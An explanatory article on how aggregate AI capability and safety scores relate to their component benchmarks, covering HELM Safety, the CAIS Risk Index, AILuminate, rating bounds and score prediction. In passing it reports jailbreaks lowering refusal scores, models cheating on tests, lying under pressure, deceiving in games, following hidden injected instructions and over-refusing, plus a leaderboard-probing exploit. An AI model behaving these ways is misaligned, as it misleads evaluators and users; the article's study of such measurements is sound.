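Because the total is an equal average of the five benchmarks, a model that refuses everything could still score fairly high. It could get full marks on the three benchmarks made up of harmful or provocative prompts, which would give it at least 0.6 out of 1 even with zeros on BBQ and XSTest.

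The choice of variant also affects how models rank. When Kaiyom and colleagues added automatically generated jailbreaks (text designed to get round a model's refusals) to the HarmBench prompts, scores fell by an average of 26% across nine models. GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4o mini without the jailbreaks (0.90 to 0.85) but lower with them (0.60 to 0.77).

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, has more recent results. It includes HELM Safety component scores for eight models as of 31 May 2026. Three of these models illustrate how component scores can relate to the total.

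| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.3 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| BBQ | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Published average | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

Gemini and Grok are tied on the published aggregate score, although Grok scores higher on four of the five benchmarks. Gemini's published score is 0.87, but its five benchmark scores average 0.70. The average is 0.87 only without its zero on BBQ, so the published score must omit that result.

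There may be a good reason for that, since BBQ questions have three options and guessing would score about 0.33. A score of exactly zero looks more like a problem with answer formatting than extreme prejudice. But Mistral's 0.14 is also well below guessing, and it counts in full. Without BBQ, Mistral would score about 0.81. Readers couldn't have learned any of this from the three totals alone.

### The CAIS Risk Index

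The Risk Index from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, averages a more varied set of tests. It runs from 0 to 100, and lower is safer. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced the index in late 2025 and named Claude Opus 4.5 the safest leading model, with a score of 33.6. In figures that the Future of Life Institute collected on 15 May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest score of eight models, at 34.8. The table compares it with two others.

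| Test | What raises the score | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.6 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Answering hazardous virology questions | 42.3 | 84.0 | 99.5 |
| Agent Red Teaming | Giving in to attacks on an AI agent | 44.5 | 41.5 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Misjudging its own accuracy | 28.1 | 41.9 | 66.3 |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | 17.1 | 9.9 | 38.5 |
| Machiavelli | Deceiving others in text-based games | 56.0 | 52.0 | 60.1 |
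| TextQuests | Doing harm in adventure games | 20.8 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Average | | 34.8 | 42.3 | 56.3 |

The test scores are not normalised, except that they are all made to run in the same direction. The first row uses part of a set of questions that experts thought a model should refuse, so its figure must be the share the model answered. The third row measures the error in the model's stated confidence. Without further normalisation, a point on one row counts as much as a point on the other, though it is hard to say why less overconfidence about exam questions should offset more help with a virus.

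The argument for combining the six tests is that results on none of them improve automatically as models get more capable. The Future of Life Institute cites research suggesting that such tests make it harder for developers to pass off gains in capability as gains in safety. This supports running all six tests, but it does little to justify averaging their scores.

The average also depends far more on some tests than on others. Across the eight models, scores differ by 58 points on virology but by only 14 on Machiavelli. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 score 42 and 84 on virology, which accounts for 7 of the 7.5 points between their averages. Without virology, the averages would be almost level, at 33.3 and 33.9, and GPT-5.5 is the safer model on three of the six tests. A reader who cares mainly about biological weapons would go by the virology scores and choose a different model from a reader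 who wants an assistant that doesn't lie under pressure.

Qwen3.6 Max ranks fifth of eight models with a score of 56.3, but it has no result for Agent Red Teaming, so its score is an average of the remaining five tests. The other seven models scored between 41.5 and 90.9 on that test. A result in that range would put Qwen's average between 53.9 and 62.1 and its rank between fourth and seventh.

### Scores that weight refusal or end in a grade

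Artificial Analysis added its own safety score, the Safety Index, on 1 December 2026. It combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether refusals hold up against common tricks (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index covers only harms that almost everybody condemns and leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is often a matter of judgement.

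The formula takes a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests of the same kind that it answers, with more weight on refusal. Including the second share lowers the score of a model that refuses everything, but how much depends on the type of mean. With two thirds of the weight on refusal, such a model would score 67 out of 100 under an arithmetic mean and close to zero under a harmonic mean.

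The system being tested also varies. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without separate safety filters. It reasons that a determined attacker would encounter each model in that form. The comparison is realistic for assessing that threat, but it partly compares whole products with models alone. A company that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filters would need a different test.

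AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades models from Poor to Excellent. In version 1.0, released in December 2024, MLCommons tests a model with prompts in twelve hazard categories and measures the percentage of responses that break its rules. Excellent requires a violation rate below 0.1%. The other grades depend on how the model's rate compares with that of a reference system made up of small open models. A model with less than half the reference rate gets Very Good, up to 1.5 times gets Good, up to three times gets Fair, and anything higher gets Poor.

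If the reference system breaks the rules in 4% of cases, models with rates of 2.1% and 5.9% both get a grade of Good, even though one fails almost three times as often. A grade can also change because MLCommons has picked a new reference system. However, the grade shows readers how a model compares with an existing system, which a score of 0.87 alone doesn't. MLCommons publishes a grade for each hazard alongside the overall one.

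### The Future of Life Institute grades companies

Unlike the scores above, the AI Safety Index grades companies. Its summer 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to governance. Many indicators concern company practices, such as protecting whistleblowers or letting outsiders test a model before release. HELM Safety and the CAIS tests are two of the nine indicators in the Current Harms domain. A model's response to a single HarmBench prompt therefore affects its HarmBench score, then its HELM Safety average, and perhaps its developer's grade.

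Seven experts read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know about. The institute sets no weights for the indicators, so the experts judge how much each one matters. The institute then converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the experts' grades within each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral last with 0.33, an F.

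This lets the experts use evidence that no formula would handle well. Meta's model had no results on any of the four safety benchmarks, but the experts gave the company a D− for Current Harms based on the remaining evidence. Google DeepMind and xAI had the same HELM Safety average of 0.87, but they got a C and an F respectively in Current Harms, which also covers incidents, privacy and military use.

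Outsiders cannot retrace the grades, because the institute keeps the individual experts' grades confidential. Even the published domain grades don't exactly reproduce the overall score. Anthropic's six letters average 2.55, but its overall score is 2.66. The institute appears to round down when it turns numbers into letters, since OpenAI's 2.28 is a C although a C+ starts at 2.3. Companies with the same letter can also differ in performance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a C+ for risk assessment, and only the accompanying text says that OpenAI leads.

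### What a reader can see beside the total

| Score | How the total is made | What a reader can see |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Weighted mean of nine evaluations | All weights; component scores on separate leaderboards |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Capability fitted to all benchmark results | Results plotted around each curve; separate scores in up to three fields |
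| HELM Safety | Mean of five benchmarks | All components and the item-level answers |
| CAIS Risk Index | Mean of six tests | All components |
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Mean weighted towards refusal | Refusal rate in a separate chart |
| AILuminate | Violation rate relative to a reference system | A grade for each hazard |
| AI Safety Index | Mean of six domain scores | Domain letters and the evidence, but not the experts' own grades |

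All of these evaluators publish more than a total. HELM Safety is the most open, because outsiders can regroup the models' answers in ways its makers never did. For example, the Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team* page provides the responses of 81 models to 995 items from one of HELM Safety's five benchmarks.

People who quote an aggregate score tend to leave out its components. The newsletter in which the Center for AI Safety announced its Risk Index explained all six tests but gave only the average for Claude Opus 4.5. Readers learned that it was the safest leading model, but they had to check the dashboard to find out how often it answered hazardous questions about viruses.

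News coverage can report results hazard by hazard, as iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* did for a set of 17 benchmarks from the safety company Gray Swan. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a better score in 0.8% of test scenarios, the lowest rate of any model, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%. Two of Google's newer models were best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in documents or web pages. A reader choosing a model to handle incoming email could use this last result directly.

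## What the total alone reveals about the parts

A reader who finds a total quoted without its components can use the formula to work out which component values are possible. This usually rules out only a few values for each component, or none. The reader can recover the exact values only if the weights are unusual or more than one total is available.

### One equation, several unknowns

A reader who knows the total and the weights has one equation for the unknown component scores. If there is only one component, the equation determines its score. Each additional component adds another way for the scores to change while the total stays the same. For example, Model A scores 90, 90 and 30 on three equally weighted hazards. Its average stays at 70 if a point moves from fraud to cyberattacks or from fraud to biological weapons, and combinations of these two moves produce every other set of scores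 with that average. With n components, there are n − 1 independent moves of this kind.

Points can be moved from one hazard's score to another without changing the average until a score reaches 0 or 100. Three scores that average 70 add up to 210, which is 90 points short of a perfect 300. If scores are whole numbers, there are 4,186 ways to divide the missing 90 points among the three hazards. In the most lopsided case, one hazard accounts for all 90 missing points and scores 10, so the total shows only that each hazard scores at least 10.

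### Bounds for a single component

The same reasoning works for any weights. Let S be the total, x a component with weight w, and R the weighted average of all the other components. Then S = wx + (1 − w)R, which gives

x = (S − (1 − w)R) / w

The reader doesn't know R, but it must lie between 0 and 100. The component is lowest when R is 100 and highest when R is 0. Since x must also lie between 0 and 100, the bounds are

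max(0, (S − 100(1 − w)) / w) ≤ x ≤ min(100, S / w)

For model A, the lower bound is 10, as before. The upper formula gives 210, so the upper bound is just 100.

These bounds rule out some scores for a component with weight w only if the total S is below 100w or above 100(1 − w). If the component has 25% of the weight, the total has to be below 25 or above 75. If it has 5%, the total has to be below 5 or above 95.

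Mistral Large 4's total is in the range that rules out no score in any single category. Raschka's (2026) online gallery of language model designs lists it at 26.0 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as of 2 November 2026. Each of the index's four categories has a weight of 0.25, so the formulas give a lower bound of −196 and an upper bound of 104, both outside the scale. The model scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge, but a model with 100 in science and 1.3 in each other category would have the same total.

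The bounds also work for groups of components, with w as the group's combined weight. Coding and science together have half the weight, so their average can't be above 52. Mistral Large 4 therefore can't be excellent at both, but it could be excellent at one.

### What a high total guarantees

Totals near the top of the scale reveal more about their parts. HELM AIR is a Stanford leaderboard based on *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a benchmark of harmful requests covering 314 specific risks from regulations and company policies. A model's score is the share of requests it refuses. The Future of Life Institute reproduced the October 2025 release's results for eight models, grouping the risks into four categories. Apart from rounding, each model's total equals the equally weighted average of its four category scores.

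| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| System and operational risks | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Content safety risks | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Societal risks | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Published total | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Lowest category score the total allows | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The total of 0.90 alone guarantees that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored at least 0.60 in every category. For GPT-5, the guaranteed minimum was 0.72. The models' lowest category scores were well above these minimums, at 0.81 and 0.83. Rounding weakens the guarantees slightly, because a published 0.90 could be as low as 0.895. Dividing that 0.005 difference by a weight of 0.25 gives 0.02, which lowers Claude's minimum to 0.58.

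GPT-5 had the higher total, but Claude did better on content safety, 0.88 to 0.83. GPT-5's lead came entirely from its scores on system and operational risks. The totals would have misled someone choosing a model for a service where users might ask for hateful or violent material.

A higher total guarantees a better content safety score only if the lower-ranked model's highest possible score is below the higher-ranked model's lowest possible score. GPT-5's lowest possible score was 0.72, so another model's total would have to be below 0.18, but the lowest of the eight totals was Grok 4's 0.40. The totals in this release therefore don't determine which model in any pair did better in any category.

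The guarantee gets weaker as the number of components grows. An equally weighted average guarantees that every component is at least 80 only if the average is at least 95 with four components, at least 98 with ten, and more than 99.9 with 314. If all 314 risks in HELM AIR had equal weight, GPT-5 could have scored its 0.93 without refusing any requests on 21 of them. That profile is unlikely, but *AIR-Bench 2024* found that even the models with the highest refusal rates were inconsistent across risks.

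The choice of formula also matters. Suppose a model gets 70 on three equally weighted hazards under each of four rules. The lowest score it could have on any hazard is:

| Rule | Lowest possible component |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10 |
| Geometric mean | 34 |
| Harmonic mean | 44 |
| Minimum | 70 |

A geometric mean of 70 would rule out a score of 30 on biological weapons, which an arithmetic mean of 70 allows. A mean win rate puts no limit on the individual scores, because it depends only on how they rank against other models' scores.

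### The same problem with voters

Social scientists knew about these bounds long before anyone tested language models. Official figures may show how a district voted and how many people of each group live there, but not how each group voted. Inferring the group figures from the district figures is called ecological inference. A group's rate corresponds to the component, its share of the population to the weight, and the district's rate to the total.

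Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis published the method of bounds for this problem in 1953. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) restates it in the same form as the bounds above. Suppose a county is 80% Democratic and 20% Republican, and 70% of its people have had a vaccine. Between 62.5% and 87.5% of the Democrats must have had it. The bounds for Republicans are 0% and 100%, because the group is small enough that any vaccination rate within it is consistent with the county's 70%.

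Elzayn and colleagues find that such bounds are often too wide to be useful. In their study of Covid-19 vaccination in US counties, they narrow the bounds by assuming that if Republicans are less likely to be vaccinated than Democrats in the same county, then people of either party are also less likely to be vaccinated in more Republican counties. About a million individual health records supported this assumption. With it, the county figures implied vaccination rates of 61–81% among Democrats and 33–56% among Republicans. The range for the gap between the parties shrank by about two thirds and no longer included zero.

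We could narrow the bounds on AI scores in a similar way. If we knew that Mistral Large 4 scored at least 10 in every category, its highest possible score in any one category would fall from 100 to 74. But we would have to learn that minimum from something other than the total, most likely the profiles of similar models.

Researchers who study voters also have the advantage that the parties' shares differ from county to county. A county where almost everybody belongs to one party gives tight bounds for that party. An aggregate score normally uses the same weights for every model, so collecting totals from more models doesn't help in this way.

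### Counting the answers behind a pass rate

Within a benchmark, each item is a component that can take only two values, pass or fail. This restricts the possibilities, but not by much. If a model passes 10 of 20 items, the number of possible answer patterns is

20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

A total of 19 passes on 20 items can come from 20 patterns of passes and failures, one for each item the model could have failed, while a total of 20 can come from only one. Totals in the middle of the scale, where a benchmark is usually best at separating models, can come from the most patterns.

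Suppose five of the 20 items are about biological weapons. The model fails all five in 3,003 of the 184,756 patterns, or 1.6%. This share is not the probability that the model fails all five, because the patterns are not equally likely. A model that helps with one request about pathogens will probably help with the next.

### When the number of passes is enough

Readers who only want to know an AI model's ability don't need the pattern of item responses if it adds no information about ability beyond the total score. This is true in the Rasch model, where all items have the same discrimination.

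Take an easy item with difficulty 0 and a hard one with difficulty 1, and suppose that a model passes exactly one of them. With discrimination set to 1, the odds of passing an item, meaning the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, are e^(ability − difficulty). The odds that the model passed the easy item and failed the hard one, rather than the reverse, are therefore

e^(ability − 0) / e^(ability − 1) = e ≈ 2.7

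When a model passes only one item, it is the easy one about 73% of the time, whether the model is weak or strong, because ability cancels out. Knowing which item it passed therefore adds nothing to what we know about its ability. Ability cancels in the same way for any number of items. Statisticians call the number of passes a sufficient statistic for ability, which means that once we have it, knowing which items the model passed adds no information about ability.

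The converse also holds. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024), in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, recount how Gerhard Fischer derived the Rasch model by requiring that the number of passes be sufficient. The derivation also assumes that there is one ability, that the chance of passing rises smoothly with it, and that answers are independent for models of equal ability. Under those assumptions, the number of passes is sufficient only in the Rasch model.

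Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use an assumption behind average scores to find flawed benchmark questions. They argue that researchers who summarise a model by its average score implicitly assume that the average is sufficient, which implies that the Rasch model holds. If it does, a model that passes one question should be at least as likely as other models to pass any other question, so questions that correlate negatively with the rest are suspicious. The team flagged 50 such questions on each of nine benchmarks and gave them to reviewers, who found flaws in up to 84% of them. On one arithmetic question, the grading software had marked "$7.00" wrong because it expected "$7".

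Truong and colleagues show that a negative correlation can also arise without any error when a test measures several abilities. On a safety benchmark that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones, a cautious model tends to pass the first kind and fail the second. If an evaluator deleted the harmless requests because they correlate negatively, the average would become a better summary only because the benchmark no longer measured over-refusal.

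### Unequal items and several abilities

The total is not sufficient for ability when items differ in discrimination. Consider two items with the same difficulty of 0.5 but discriminations of 2 and 0.5, and a model that passes only one. The chance that it passed the more discriminating item is 18% if its ability is −0.5 and 82% if its ability is 1.5, so which item it passed is evidence about its ability. To keep all the information about ability, the evaluator has to add up the discriminations of the items passed, which gives a pass on the more discriminating item four times the weight of a pass on the other.

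Treating the total as sufficient can change decisions about individuals. *A One-Parameter Diagnostic Classification Model with Familiar Measurement Properties* (2023) compares two models that classify people as proficient or not proficient. The restricted model, in which the total is sufficient, gave everyone with the same total the same result. The more flexible model could give people with the same total different results if that total was between two and five.

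Sijtsma and colleagues concede that the Rasch model rarely fits real test data well, but they defend using the plain total for ranking. If a test measures one ability, and more of that ability never lowers the chance of passing an item, then groups with more passes have higher average ability. This holds regardless of exactly how the chance of passing changes with ability. In many of their simulations, the number of passes correlated more closely with true ability than a two-parameter model's estimate did. This is a good argument for ranking AI models by a simple count when a test measures one thing.

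With several abilities, the total can fail badly. Suppose a test has two items on cyberattacks and two on biological weapons, all equally difficult and with discrimination 1, and that each subject has its own ability. A model passes two of the four. The odds that it passed both cyberattack items, as opposed to both biological weapons items, are

e^(2 × (cyberattack ability − biological weapons ability))

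The odds are even if the two abilities are equal, and about 55 to 1 if the first is two units higher. Because the abilities don't cancel out of the odds, the pattern contains information about the difference between them that a total of 2 omits.

The solution in this case is to keep a subtotal for each ability. *On multidimensional item response theory* (2007) calls a test "simple structure" if each item measures only one ability. The probability of all the answers can then be split into one piece for each ability, unless the analyst also assumes something about how abilities are related in the population. If the items within each subject have equal discrimination, each subtotal is sufficient for its own ability, so an evaluation of three hazards needs three subtotals. When single items draw on several abilities, the probability can't be split this way, and subtotals by subject may not be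 enough either.

In the Rasch model, a reader who knows the items' difficulties can use the total to estimate one ability, and from that calculate the expected pass rate on each hazard. The actual pass rates will differ from these by chance, so even in this model the total doesn't recover the hazard scores exactly.

### Weights that make every total unique

An evaluator can choose weights that make the result on each item exactly recoverable from a single total. For example, if three pass-or-fail items have weights of 1, 2 and 4, and the total is the sum of the weights of the items passed, then each of the eight possible patterns of results gives a different total from 0 to 7. A total of 5 can only be 4 + 1, so the model passed the first and third items and failed the second. With equal weights, the eight patterns would give only four different totals.

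Such weights would make a poor benchmark, because with 20 items the heaviest would have just over half of the total weight. The evaluator would also have to publish the score to many digits. A score from 0 to 100 with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, which is enough to identify the pattern on nine items but not on ten.

In machine learning competitions, however, contestants can choose the weights themselves. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, used this to recover the hidden answers of a contest on the Kaggle website. Contestants sorted cervical scans into three categories by submitting a probability for each category of each scan. The website returned their log-loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the correct category) over all scans. A confident answer adds a lot to the log-loss if it is wrong and almost nothing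 if it is right.

In one of Whitehill's examples, a contestant assigns probabilities to three categories for each of two scans. For the first scan, the probabilities are e⁻², e⁻¹ and the remainder. For the second, they are e⁻⁸, e⁻⁴ and the remainder. Depending on which category is correct, the first scan adds 2, 1 or about 0.7 to the total log-loss, and the second adds 8, 4 or about 0.02. If the website gives an average log-loss of 3, the total is 6. Only 2 + 4 gives 6, so the correct answers are the first category for the first scan and the second category for the second.

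In the real contest, Whitehill worked through the 512 test scans mostly in batches of four and later six. After fewer than 100 submissions he had every answer, which gave him a perfect log-loss of zero and fourth place among 848 contestants. He had not trained any software to analyse the scans. But the organisers based the final ranking on a larger set of scans, and he dropped to 225th.

Limited precision kept the batches small. Six scans with three categories have 729 possible sets of answers, and seven have 2,187. The log-losses for all these sets have to fit in a limited range and still differ enough to tell apart. Whitehill never found probabilities that worked for seven scans.

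The method also depends on the metric. An earlier paper, Whitehill's *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (2015), looks at the AUC, which for yes-or-no questions is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher guess than a randomly chosen "no" case. With four cases and guesses of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, an AUC of 0.75 fits only one set of answers, while a perfect AUC of 1 fits three, so in this example the lower score reveals more about the answers.

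For larger tests, the AUC mostly gives partial information. If a contestant has an AUC of 0.985 on 100 cases and knows that 45 of them are "no" and 55 are "yes", the seven cases with the lowest guesses must all be "no" and the 17 with the highest must all be "yes", but the rest remain uncertain. Whitehill proves that for any AUC strictly between 0 and 1, the number of sets of answers consistent with it can grow exponentially with the size of the test.

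### Several totals for the same model

Ordinary weights are enough to recover the components if an evaluator publishes several totals of them. In general, n totals determine n components, provided that no total can be calculated from the others.

Suppose a reader knows that model A has 70 with equal weights and 78 when cyberattacks and fraud each have 0.4 of the weight and biological weapons 0.2. If b is the biological weapons score, the other two add up to 210 − b, so

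0.4 × (210 − b) + 0.2 × b = 78

which gives b = 30. Two totals have recovered the score that a safety evaluator would most want to know. They also show that cyberattacks and fraud add up to 180, so each must be between 80 and 100, but not how the 180 is divided. A third total with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 wouldn't help, because it also treats cyberattacks and fraud alike. A reader could have predicted the result, 66, from the first two.

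Rounding is a bigger problem here than with a single total. In general, b equals six times the first total minus five times the second. If both totals are rounded to whole numbers, each may be off by up to half a point, so b could be anywhere from 24.5 to 35.5. This error grows as the two sets of weights become more alike.

An evaluator who publishes averages with and without a sensitive hazard also reveals the score on that hazard. Model A's three scores add up to 210. Without biological weapons, its average is 90, so the other two scores add up to 180 and the biological weapons score is 210 − 180 = 30.

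A reader who knows the total and all components but one can calculate the missing one. Mistral Large 4's total of 26.0 is an average of four category scores, so they should sum to 104.0. Subtracting the scores for knowledge work, coding and general knowledge leaves 12.8 for science, compared with a listed score of 13.0. Raschka warns, though, that the category scores may not average to the official total, because the index keeps each model's original AA-Briefcase rating. If the current rating moved by 100 points, the category score for knowledge work would move by 3 points, and so would the estimate for science.

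Published aggregate scores seldom provide enough equations to recover every component score. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes six further aggregate scores for fields such as law, medicine and engineering, which put different weights on overlapping tests. These six scores draw on about 13 distinct components, so the component scores can change in at least seven independent ways without changing any of the six aggregates. Four of the six also include a specialist knowledge test that no other score uses, so each of those four adds an unknown as well as an equation.

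Comparing two of the scores can still be informative. The finance and strategy scores give the same weight to office work, business knowledge and long documents. If those components have the same values in both, they cancel when we subtract one score from the other:

finance − strategy = 0.15 × reasoning + 0.10 × avoiding made-up answers − 0.25 × using business apps

If a model scores 5 points higher on finance than on strategy, its average on those two components, weighted 60 to 40, must be 20 points above its score for using business apps. A reader can work this out without seeing any of the three scores.

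A new version of an aggregate score gives another equation for working out the component scores only if the components stay the same. When Artificial Analysis updated its Intelligence Index in August 2026, it upgraded the judge models and replaced one test with a newer version, and scores rose slightly. A model's old and new totals therefore came from partly different components, so subtracting one from the other would mix changes in the tests with differences between the model's scores.

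## How well capability components can be predicted from other scores

A model's total score rarely narrows down its component scores, but other models' scores often do. Models that write better code usually also do better on mathematics and science exams, so a published coding score is evidence about an unpublished mathematics score.

### How closely capability scores move together

Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks, chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common. For each pair it calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Another passage on the same page gives 15 benchmarks and swaps the last two figures.)

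A correlation of 0.73 between models' ranks on two benchmarks means that ranks on one account for only about half of the variation in ranks on the other (0.73² ≈ 0.53). Suppose the same correlation holds for the scores themselves, and scores on the second benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points. Predictions from the first benchmark would then typically be off by about 14 points. If the scores also follow bell curves, then for two randomly chosen models, the one that scores higher on the first benchmark also scores higher on the second a little over three-quarters of the time.

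The correlation also depends on which models the evaluator compares. Suppose each score is the sum of a general level and a benchmark-specific part with a standard deviation of 10 points. Among models released over several years, the general level might have a standard deviation of 20 points, which gives a correlation of 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8. Among current leading models, it might be only 5 points, which gives a correlation of 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. The 0.73 figure therefore overstates how useful the correlation is to a buyer choosing between current models.

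Models' scores on different tasks are correlated partly because larger models tend to be better at most things. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns found an average rank correlation of 0.64 between open models' scores on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. The correlation fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score that each model's size predicted, so size explains only part of it.

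### Filling in the gaps in a table of scores

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) uses these correlations in a general prediction method called BenchPress. The paper collects public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks as of May 2026, mostly from AI companies' own publications. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 cells in the resulting table (23.3%) contain a score, and BenchPress predicts the rest.

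The method assumes that the table is close to rank 2. In a rank-2 table, each model has two numbers, each benchmark has two numbers, and

score = model's first × benchmark's first + model's second × benchmark's second

The 84 models and 133 benchmarks have only 434 unknowns altogether. The 2,604 known scores give about six equations per unknown, whereas a total score gives one equation for all of a model's components. The equations from the known scores hold only approximately, and only if the models follow a common pattern.

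BenchPress works in five steps:

1. It converts each percentage s to ln(s / (100 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100. Going from 90% to 99% then counts more than six times as much as going from 50% to 59%.
2. It standardises the scores on each benchmark.
3. It makes a first guess for each missing score from the model's average on its known benchmarks and the benchmark's average over its known models.
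4. It corrects the guess with the rank-2 formula. Starting from random numbers for the benchmarks, it finds the two numbers for each model that best fit what the first guess got wrong on known scores. It then keeps the models' numbers fixed and updates the benchmarks' numbers, and alternates until the values settle. A penalty on large numbers makes it less likely to fit noise.
5. It averages the results from several random starts and reverses the first two steps to get percentages again.

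Suppose a model is 0.5 standard deviations above average on its known benchmarks. Its two numbers are 1.0 and −0.5, and the target benchmark's are 0.4 and 0.6. The correction is 1.0 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1, and adding it to 0.5 gives a prediction 0.6 standard deviations above the benchmark's average. If that average is 50% and one standard deviation is one unit on the stretched scale, the predicted score is about 65%. The method therefore describes each model with three numbers, its average and the two used in the correction.

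Zeng and Papailiopoulos give two reasons for choosing rank 2. First, when they hid some known scores and predicted them with different ranks, the error was lowest at rank 2. Second, in blocks of the table with no gaps, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation between models.

The second result is weaker evidence than it appears because the blocks are small, ranging from 42 models on four benchmarks to six models on 13. Six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so two factors would explain a large share of the variation even in random scores. The first result shows how many factors the data can support, which may be fewer than the number that actually shape the models' scores. More than three quarters of the table is empty, so a third factor could be real and still make predictions worse because there are too few scores to estimate it well.

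### How accurate the predictions are

To test BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeatedly hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the other half and the other models' scores. The table compares BenchPress's median error with that of simpler methods and of GPT-5.5, which received the scores of five similar models as examples.

| Method | Median error in points |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's average over other models | 10–11 |
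| The same average, adjusted for the model's overall strength | About 8 |
| BenchPress | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5, without the names of models and benchmarks | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.5, with the names | 3.5 |

GPT-5.5 predicts scores more accurately when given names, perhaps because it has memorized published results. Some of BenchPress's error comes from the public scores, since running the same test with different software can change a score by more than 5 points.

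The second row is the closest of these results to a prediction from an aggregate score, and its error is nearly twice that of BenchPress. The method is crude, so a better use of the total might narrow the gap. But BenchPress usually starts from about 15 of a model's component scores, because models in the table have 31 known scores on average. Its success therefore doesn't show that anyone can recover a profile from a total.

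Epoch AI's aggregate score has a median rank correlation of 0.90 with its component benchmarks, partly because it is calculated from them. The correlations range from 0.46 to 0.96. At 0.46, the aggregate score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in models' ranks on the benchmark.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also looked for a small set of tests that would predict scores on the others. Their best five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, which cover science questions, expert exams, competitive programming, general knowledge and visual puzzles. Predictions from these five had a median error of 3.93 points. A cheaper set, which replaces three of the five with one coding and two mathematics tests, had a median error of 4.55 points.

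Both figures make the predictions look somewhat more accurate than they are. The researchers chose the five benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error. They also counted the five revealed scores as predictions with zero error, and these make up about a sixth of the total for a model with 31 known scores.

This way of counting matters even more in their test on new models. They took 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1, and for each one trained BenchPress only on models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score from the new model, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. For Grok 3 Beta, ten known scores reduced the median error to 0.5. But Grok 3 Beta has only 21 scores in the table, so ten of the errors were zero by definition, and the median is the smallest of the other eleven. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a fairer test because it has 79 scores. Its median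 error was 7.0 points with five known scores and 5.7 with ten.

BenchPress orders models better than these errors might suggest. When two models' true scores on a benchmark were at least 5 points apart, it put them in the right order 92% of the time. It was less reliable at identifying the top models, as its predicted top tenth for a benchmark typically included 72% of the models that were actually in the top tenth.

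The researchers also found that a benchmark's scores are harder to predict when they vary widely between models, when few models have taken the test, and when no other benchmark correlates strongly with it. A model's scores are harder to predict if few of them are known, if no other model has a similar profile, or if the rest of the table is out of date. Errors are also larger for weaker models and for those that don't reason step by step before answering. The benchmark most weakly correlated with any other was a set of safety tests, whose highest correlation was 0.62, with a coding test.

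The method also works on other collections of scores, though its advantage over guessing each benchmark's median varies. Its median error was 2.9 points on results from Stanford's HELM leaderboards, compared with 4.1 for guessing the median, and 2.9 points on a larger public archive, compared with 7.0. On the August 2026 update of the researchers' own table, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, its median error was 4.4 points.

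### One general ability or several

Whether such predictions keep working depends on why the scores are correlated. Researchers have looked for the cause using factor analysis and principal component analysis. The latter finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

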